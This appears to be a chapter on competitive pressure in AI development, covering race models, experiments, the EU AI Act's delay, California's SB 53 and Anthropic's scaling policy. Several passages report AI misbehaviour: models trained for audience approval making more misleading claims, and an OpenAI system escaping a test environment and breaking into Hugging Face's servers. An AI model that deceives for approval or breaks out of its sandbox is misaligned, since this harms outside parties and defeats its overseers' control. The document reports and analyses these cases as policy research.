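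Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information can increase the risk. If each of the two fully hostile teams learns its own capability, or if both learn each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. Teams that don't know where they stand have less reason to do either. This complicates the case for more openness among AI companies, but the result applies only to information about capability. A conditional commitment needs information about whether rivals are keeping their guardrails, which Armstrong and colleagues did not model.

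Adding teams can be harmful, but it increases safety when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

### When regulation helps and when it does harm

The teams in that model work out their best choice at once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy the strategies of those who are doing well. In each round of the race, a developer acts either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is faster. An unsafe developer risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. Some developers always act safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. The paper calculates which of these strategies would spread through a population of 100 developers.

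When the final prize is close and large, the outcome depends on two thresholds for the risk that an unsafe developer suffers a setback. Suppose unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones. If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive s times as fast, but each developer keeps its winnings only if it avoids a setback, so universal safety is better for the group once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s. Safe habits spread by imitation only above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and gets half of it against another unsafe one.

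If unsafe development is 50% faster, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. When the risk is above 78%, developers learn caution without any law. Between 33% and 78%, they cut corners even though all of them would do better if nobody did, so regulation helps. Below 33%, cutting corners makes developers better off on average, and a rule against it does more harm by delaying benefits than good by preventing setbacks. With more than two developers in a race, they no longer learn caution on their own at any level of risk, because someone in the group will probably cut corners and win.

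If the prize is far off, developers depend on their income from each round, and most of them are careful. Han and colleagues found that some developers are then more careful than is good for the group, so heavy monitoring does harm.

The case against regulation is weaker than it looks, because the thresholds compare only developers' payoffs. The researchers extended the model to setbacks that the racers share, but the woman who gets an unexplained refusal in the housing benefit example is not in the race. If outsiders bear part of the harm, regulation becomes worthwhile at a lower risk. It would still be difficult in practice, because a government would need to know roughly how risky the technology is and how near the prize is, and experts disagree about both.

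### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested the idea on human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and earned more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100, but a winner who had played Unsafe risked losing everything. That risk rose with the share of rounds they had played Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished.

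The data did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% played no more safely than those who faced 60%, and willingness to gamble in a separate test did not predict Unsafe play. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the early results, chose Unsafe more often than the others.

The more interesting results came from exploring the data afterwards. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. That fits the idea that firms match each other's corner-cutting, but it may partly reflect pairs who were reckless throughout. The preregistered statistical model accounts for differences between pairs. In that model, the effect is less than half as large as in the comparable later analysis and falls just short of statistical significance by the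 usual standard.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, trailing players were more likely to choose Unsafe, but that result is significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

Every participant also had a rival, with no comparison group of people who developed alone, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. It suggests only how people treat each other once they are in a race. The Future of Life Institute, which published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, helped fund the research. The researchers, to their credit, reported the failed predictions plainly.

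Language models are not yet a substitute for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same game, in races of two to five players, and found no common strategy. Models that recalled the rules well could still be bad at tracking the race or calculating their expected payoff.

### Language models trained to win customers and votes

Competition can also change a product without anyone deciding to drop a guardrail. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small, freely available language models, Qwen and Llama, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another AI model played the audience of twenty people, who each compared two versions of every text and chose one. The researchers then trained the models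 on the versions the majority preferred. In a variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

Another AI model then checked the texts for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for the variant with comments. The gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeds 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain | What the checker looked for | Before training | After training |
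|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misleading product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misleading product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. The researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful throughout, but the instruction was losing its effect. At least in sales, the gains also carried over to human judges, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

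The pattern is not uniform. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading although they hardly won more customers, so commercial success cannot be the whole explanation. The training itself may have made the models less factually accurate. El and Zou could not rule this out because they compared the trained models only with untrained ones, not with models trained for a harmless purpose.

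Results also varied with the audience. When the researchers described the simulated people only by traits such as age, education and income, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric rose again, but election disinformation did not rise on average. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real markets, where customers return faulty goods and competitors complain about false advertising.

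### Inside companies

Most large AI companies employ people to prevent such problems, but competition can weaken their influence even when their job titles stay the same. For example, a company's safety reviewers might normally have six weeks before a launch. When a rival announces a similar product, the company brings its own launch forward by a month, leaving the reviewers two weeks. It does this without breaking any rule or changing its published principles. The reviewers can advise against the launch but not stop it, and the legal, policy and engineering departments each assume that another will raise the alarm.

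Frimpong (2026) names this process in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*. Unlike ethics washing, ethics suppression concerns a company's internal decisions. It happens when formal oversight exists but no longer affects those decisions. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, press reports and academic work. He found visible ethics structures in all four, but concluded that they often had only an advisory role when pressure to launch was high. He points to Google's dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and its later cuts to ethics teams.

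A qualitative study like this can show how oversight might lose influence, but not how often it does or whether competition is the cause. Frimpong had no access to internal discussions and coded all the documents himself. He chose companies partly because they had known controversies, and all four faced strong competition, so he had no company under weaker competition to compare them with. Gebru and Mitchell had both left Google by early 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT set off the current commercial race. He found much less visible conflict at Microsoft but still counted it as an example of the risk, so it is hard to see what evidence from these four companies would have counted against his theory.

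There is little evidence from actual markets, and Fernández Domingos and Han described direct evidence on races of this kind as limited. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a broader "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to those risks if they wait.

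According to the same report, however, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These policies set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards they trigger. Several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Competition was strong that year, so it does not always lead companies to drop safeguards. But most of these measures were voluntary, and publishing a framework may require very little of a company.

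Where data are missing, experts have offered their judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 if current practices continued. Their average estimate fell to 10% or below in a scenario with practical countermeasures, so they apparently thought the risk could be reduced. Han is one of the study's co-authors, most of whom took part as experts, so the survey is not fully independent of the race models.

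### The argument that a worse rival would win

Company leaders respond that if they slow down, someone less careful will win, so keeping up is a way of serving humanity. Tan finds versions of this argument in statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In his model, a player who believes its rival is less safe has an extra motive to deploy first. This motive grows with the size of the feared disaster, so the people most worried about AI may hurry the most.

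The argument rests on several claims about the world, and evidence could count against each of them.

| Premise | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| The rival will get there anyway | Rivals slow down when the leader does, or cannot advance without its ideas or equipment |
| The rival is less careful | Outside testers apply the same tests to both firms and find no difference, or find the rival safer |
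| Whoever wins gets lasting control | The lead keeps changing hands, and firms that come second still influence how people use AI |
| The firm stays more careful while it keeps up | It drops guardrails when rivals overtake it |
| Keeping up does not make the rival more reckless | The rival shortens its tests or brings launches forward in response |

Firms are poor judges of whether their rivals are less careful than they are. If two firms each think the other is less careful, at least one is wrong.

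It is also hard to keep up with a rival while staying careful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a disaster is 5% if a careful firm wins and 25% if its reckless rival does. If the careful firm keeps its guardrail, it wins only 20% of the time, and the overall risk is 21%. If it drops the guardrail, it wins half the time, but its own risk rises. If that risk rises to 15%, the overall risk falls to 20%, and the argument for dropping the guardrail holds. If it rises to 20%, the overall risk is 22.5%, even though the firm is still safer than its rival. And if the rival responds by cutting corners until its own risk reaches 30%, the overall risk is 22.5% even when the careful firm's risk rises only to 15%, so dropping the guardrail makes a disaster more likely.

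So the argument can be sound, but only if the firm remains much better than its rival after giving up the guardrail and the rival does not react. A firm that relied on the argument in good faith would publish its estimates of both effects and say what evidence would make it stop.

The argument that someone worse would otherwise do the work, even when sound, leaves out something that matters on the rights reading of the principle. Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical weapons. A colleague offers him a job developing them and points out that a keener man will take it if he refuses. Williams thought it far too quick to conclude that George must accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Likewise, suppose a vendor sells a city a program that refuses benefits without giving reasons. The vendor wrongs the applicants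 even if a rival would have sold something worse, because they still don't get the reasons they are owed.

### Talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh offer a different reply in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which warned that talk of a race can itself be dangerous because it encourages developers to cut corners and makes rivals less willing to cooperate. Someone who justifies haste by pointing to the race may be helping to create it. Han and colleagues cited the paper when they suggested that talk about how near the finish line is might strongly affect the outcome. In their model, a close, large prize makes recklessness spread.

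The two-firm example shows how a false belief could do this. Suppose that customers care about safety more than the managers realise, so that a firm that drops the test alone would win 60% of the time, not 80%. Dropping the test would then be a mistake, because against a rival that kept it, a firm would earn 40.8 by dropping the test and 47 by keeping it. But if the managers of both firms believe the figure is 80%, both firms drop the test. Each then wins half the time, as its managers expected, so neither learns that it was wrong.

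The present race may still be real even if this reply is right. A company that stopped talking about rivals would still lose customers to them if they had better products. But the size of the advantage from cutting corners is usually a guess, and the people guessing often benefit from a high estimate, for example by attracting investors' money or government support. When the head of one company publicly warns that a dangerous competitor is about to win, the competitor's managers can give their own investors the same warning about that company.

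## The principle in law: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

A fine that exceeds what a firm gains by cutting corners can stop a race to the bottom. But a legislature first has to write the duty into law, then keep it there when the companies it covers complain about the cost. The European Union has attempted this for most uses of AI. California and New York have passed narrower laws that apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

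### From "human-centric" to legal duties

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) called for human-centric AI and listed seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight. The guidelines were voluntary. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. He complained that the group had dropped the phrase from the final text, and he called the outcome ethics washing.

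The EU chose binding rules for AI, while most regulators elsewhere kept to guidelines and recommendations, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the law aims to improve the EU's internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Recital 6, as published by the compliance firm Prighter, describes AI as "a tool for people" that should ultimately improve their well-being. Recital 7 refers to the experts' guidelines.

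Recitals in the EU AI Act help courts interpret its articles but create no obligations themselves, and the Act does not define "human-centric". It binds companies through more specific duties, which become stricter as the risk increases.

Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in unrelated settings. Metzinger's red lines included social scoring and autonomous weapons, but the Act doesn't apply to military uses.

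The tier below the bans covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

General-purpose models have had their own rules since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10^25 calculations to train, the law presumes that it poses "systemic" risks, and its developer must also test for those risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

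A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaching most other duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software vendor sells a supermarket chain a tool that ranks applicants for store manager jobs. The vendor trained it on the careers of the chain's past managers, most of whom never took a long break from work. An applicant who spent three years caring for her mother comes 412th out of 600, and the recruiter opens only the top 50 files. In a similar real case, Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as Reuters reported in 2018.

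The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A vendor can claim an exemption for a tool that does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files by date, but not for one that profiles people.

| Who | What they must do | Who checks | Maximum fine | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and employer | Never infer candidates' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons | National authority | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 2 February 2025 |
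| Vendor | Examine training data for bias; document the tool; build in logs and human oversight; give the employer instructions | The vendor itself before sale; a national authority afterwards | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 |
| Employer | Appoint trained overseers with authority to overrule the tool; tell applicants about it; keep logs for at least six months | National authority | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 |

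If everyone did their job, the vendor would notice that the tool penalises career breaks, which women take more often than men, and would correct it or warn the supermarket. The recruiter would know about the weakness and read some applications from lower down the list. The applicant could ask the supermarket for a clear explanation of the tool's role in her rejection, and complain to the national authority.

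The checking is weaker than the list of duties suggests, because the vendor certifies its own tool. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve outside assessors, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Inspectors may examine the ranking tool later, but they will probably never examine most tools.

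A supermarket chain with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A small vendor faces the lower of the two limits rather than the higher, so one with a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €1.2 million. The fines go to public funds, and the Act gives the applicant no compensation. She could sue under existing discrimination law but would have trouble proving how the tool treated her. The Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025.

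She also has to wait, because the amendment delayed the duties by 16 months from their original start date of 2 August 2026. It did not change the start date of her right to an explanation, but that right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the articles that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. She probably can't use that right before then.

Even after that date, the rules may not apply to this tool. If the vendor puts it on the market by 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change. A rival who launches two days later must comply from the first sale. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the amendment gives vendors 16 more months to qualify, and so a reason to launch early. Software changes often, which may limit the damage, although vendors and regulators will no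 doubt disagree about which changes are significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that already uses software to refuse housing benefit could therefore have more than three and a half years from now to make it comply.

### Two objections from researchers

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, counted at least 84 initiatives that had issued principles for AI and argued that principles would achieve little by themselves. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), he compared AI development with medicine, whose ethics also rest on a few broad principles. Doctors share the aim of improving their patients' health and owe those patients loyalty. They also have centuries of professional norms, tested ways of applying their principles to cases, and regulators who can end their careers. AI developers had none of this, he wrote,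 and agreement on words like "fairness" could hide deep disagreement about what to do.

The Act partly answers this by creating legal accountability, with named duty-holders and large fines. It doesn't create a duty of loyalty, so the vendor in the example still works for the supermarket and owes the applicant very little. Mittelstadt turned out to be right about methods. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves European standards bodies to work out what they mean in practice. The Commission asked for those standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline, and their lateness became the official reason for delaying the law.

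Ben Green objects to human oversight itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms and compared them with research on how people behave. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, because they accept the software's mistakes and also overrule its correct advice. In experiments he had run earlier with Yiling Chen, participants who saw a computer's risk scores for criminal defendants could not judge how accurate the scores were, and did not rely on them less when they were less accurate. Green thought such policies could do harm, because they make faulty software look safe and shift the blame for its errors to the people overseeing it.

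The same seems to be true of hiring. Kyra Wilson and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to choose candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. With neutral advice or none, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers, not professional recruiters, so the figure may not apply to real hiring, but it suggests that having a recruiter review the AI's recommendations would not have helped candidate 412.

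Article 14 of the Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much, but being aware of the bias does not remove it. Article 26 requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Green proposed that before a public body adopts an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The Act has no such requirement, so a supermarket whose recruiters never overrule the tool might still comply.

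The 2026 amendment probably made this slightly worse. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to support it and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

### The case for delay

Pressure against the Act grew almost as soon as it became law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology, partly because of overlapping and inconsistent rules, too little investment and a fragmented market. A year later he called for pausing the Act's high-risk stage until the EU better understood its drawbacks. By then the heads of more than 40 European companies, including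 Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had also called for a pause.

Their case has some force, because a vendor with 12 staff has to understand much the same rules as one with 12,000. An American competitor can also develop a product at home and deal with EU rules once the product makes money, whereas a European start-up faces them at its first sale. The argument is weaker for competition inside Europe, because the Act applies to everyone who sells there, wherever they are based. The high-risk duties had not begun, so all the figures for their cost were forecasts, often from the companies that would have to pay.

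The Commission at first refused to delay the duties. On 4 July 2025 its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "there is no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed the delay as part of a package of changes to digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The resulting regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. Systems that the Act lists by use, like the ranking tool, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

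The official reasons for the delay were that the standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities that were supposed to enforce the law. Without the standards and authorities, the legislators wrote, costs would rise "in a way that does not justify maintaining their initial date of application". They also said the changes would not reduce the protection of health, safety and rights.

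Critics doubted this. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called the wider package, which also included changes to privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. The EU's data protection authorities were more measured, but in January 2026 they too expressed concern about postponing protections while AI was spreading so quickly. They also objected to a proposal to let companies stop registering systems they had themselves exempted from the high-risk rules. The final law keeps that registration in a simpler form, so the criticism had some effect.

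The missing standards explain only part of the delay. A vendor can hardly prove that its tool is accurate enough when nobody has settled how to measure accuracy, but an employer needs no technical standard to tell an applicant that software will rank her, and the legislators postponed that duty too. The missing authorities are a better reason for postponing it, since a duty that nobody enforces mostly burdens honest firms, but governments caused that delay themselves. The Commission was also late. It was due to explain by February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, but its draft guidelines appeared at about the same time as the final text of the Omnibus, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The softer rule on AI literacy had nothing to do with standards, and EU legislators justified it partly by citing the burden on smaller companies.

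So the high-risk duties have not yet held. The EU kept the text but postponed the date when they apply from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay gives vendors 16 more months to comply and leaves people like the rejected applicant without protection in the meantime. It also puts firms that had prepared for August 2026 at a disadvantage, because they have already spent money that slower rivals could save or spend later, and they may put off preparing for the new deadline as a result.

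Even so, the Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose models stayed in force, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the amendment as "a broad pause".

### The ban on "nudification" apps

Under the same amendment, it has been illegal in the EU since 2 December 2026 to sell or use AI to make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban followed public anger in early 2026 over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had produced sexualised images of real women and children at users' request.

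The ban covers apps built to make the forbidden material. It also covers general image generators if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters and a process for handling reported misuse. Users break the law only if they try to make the forbidden material. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, or medical images made with consent. The highest fines apply because the prohibition is part of Article 5.

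This is a good example of the principle becoming an enforceable rule. An inspector can check compliance by typing in a request and looking at the output. The rule was also fairly easy to pass, since no government wanted to defend nudification apps and large developers could comply using safeguards that many of them already had. Rules for the ranking tool are harder to enforce, because its harm can't be seen in any single case, and harder to pass, because thousands of respectable employers want to use it.

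### Company frameworks as a legal duty

American states took a different approach. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily since 2023. California required the largest developers to publish them, but let the companies decide most of the contents.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. Both houses passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out the most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

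New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, also after being weakened. The version that legislators passed that June would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the fines by 90%. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, had named the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target in the congressional elections.

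| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | EU AI Act, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Much the same | Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
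| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The thresholds and deadlines cited for SB 53 come from Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and he can also seek penalties for false or misleading statements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries of the incidents that companies report.

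SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes but sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, remarked to Fortune (2026) on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company chooses its own framework and must describe it honestly, but may change it at any time. If a rival pulls ahead, the company can lawfully weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. Detailed promises also carry more legal risk than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to be vague.

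The law can still help two competing firms that would each keep a safety test if they could trust the other to do the same. Published frameworks, whistleblowers and penalties for lying make it harder for either firm to drop the test in secret. If a firm drops it openly, these measures only expose the firm to criticism.

SB 53's $1 million penalty is small compared with the European one. It equals about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest developer the law counts as large, and far fewer hours' revenue for the leading companies. Delaying a major model by a few weeks would cost those companies far more than the penalty.

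### Enforcement in California

SB 53 faced its first test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its own safety framework. The group argued that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

A second complaint, in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new law, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control over the model. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier in any category. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed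 the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and regarded the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. On these facts the complaint looks strong, although no court has ruled on it, and OpenAI may have made assessments that it didn't publish.

The omission mattered more because in July OpenAI's software had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

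On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. He accuses it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and alleges that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). He blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he is right, the case is an example of competitive pressure at work, but the court has not yet heard the evidence. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

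Neither Barmann nor Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, mentions a claim under SB 53. Older, more general laws may suit the state better. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the risky practices, which could cost it far more than SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation. SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody.

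### Federal attempts to override state laws

The state laws may not last. Under the US Constitution, Congress can pre-empt (override) state laws. The technology industry and the Trump administration have sought this for AI since 2025, arguing that companies cannot compete with China while following fifty different sets of rules. The objection to differing state rules is reasonable in principle, but less so for frontier models, because New York deliberately copied much of California's law.

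Congress's first attempt to pre-empt state AI laws would have put little in their place. In mid-2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In November President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and a month later he signed an executive order to pursue a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but a president cannot override them by himself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update.

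States kept legislating. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the next federal draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it set federal requirements for frontier developers.

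Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the pre-emption. They warned that the pre-emption would limit what they could do while AI was advancing quickly. LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

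The sponsors tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a national, risk-based framework. The bill would require safety frameworks and, unlike SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, independent outside checks. According to the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, it would also pre-empt state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. In September senators were negotiating a stricter draft. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and, like the FRONTIER Act, override state laws.

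Pre-emption therefore no longer has to mean deregulation. A federal power to block dangerous models would be a much stronger safeguard than requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. It would also bind every American developer, so none would lose business to a domestic rival by complying. The states risk having Congress override their laws in return for federal powers that a later administration chooses not to use. OpenAI and Anthropic both support comprehensive federal legislation, but by mid-November 2026 Congress had not passed it, and SB 53 remained in force.

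## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy went further than the laws California and New York later passed, because Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The company withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026.

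### The 2023 policy

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crossed a threshold, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need.

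*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards were not ready in time. Suppose the company finished training a model in March and found that it could guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, but the filters to block such requests would not be ready until June. Anthropic would have to keep the model off the market for three months while rivals sold theirs.

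*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how the escape clause in Anthropic's promise to pause widened. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help to prevent it. Under version 2, of October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. From then on the promise depended on what rivals did, although many readers still treated it as unconditional.

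The ASL-3 safeguards did get a real test in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model would not help novices with chemical or biological weapons. It switched the safeguards on, including classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The classifiers sometimes block harmless questions and annoy paying customers, and running them required work from many departments. Anthropic could have avoided these problems by declaring that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it used the safeguards anyway and calls the burden "reasonable".

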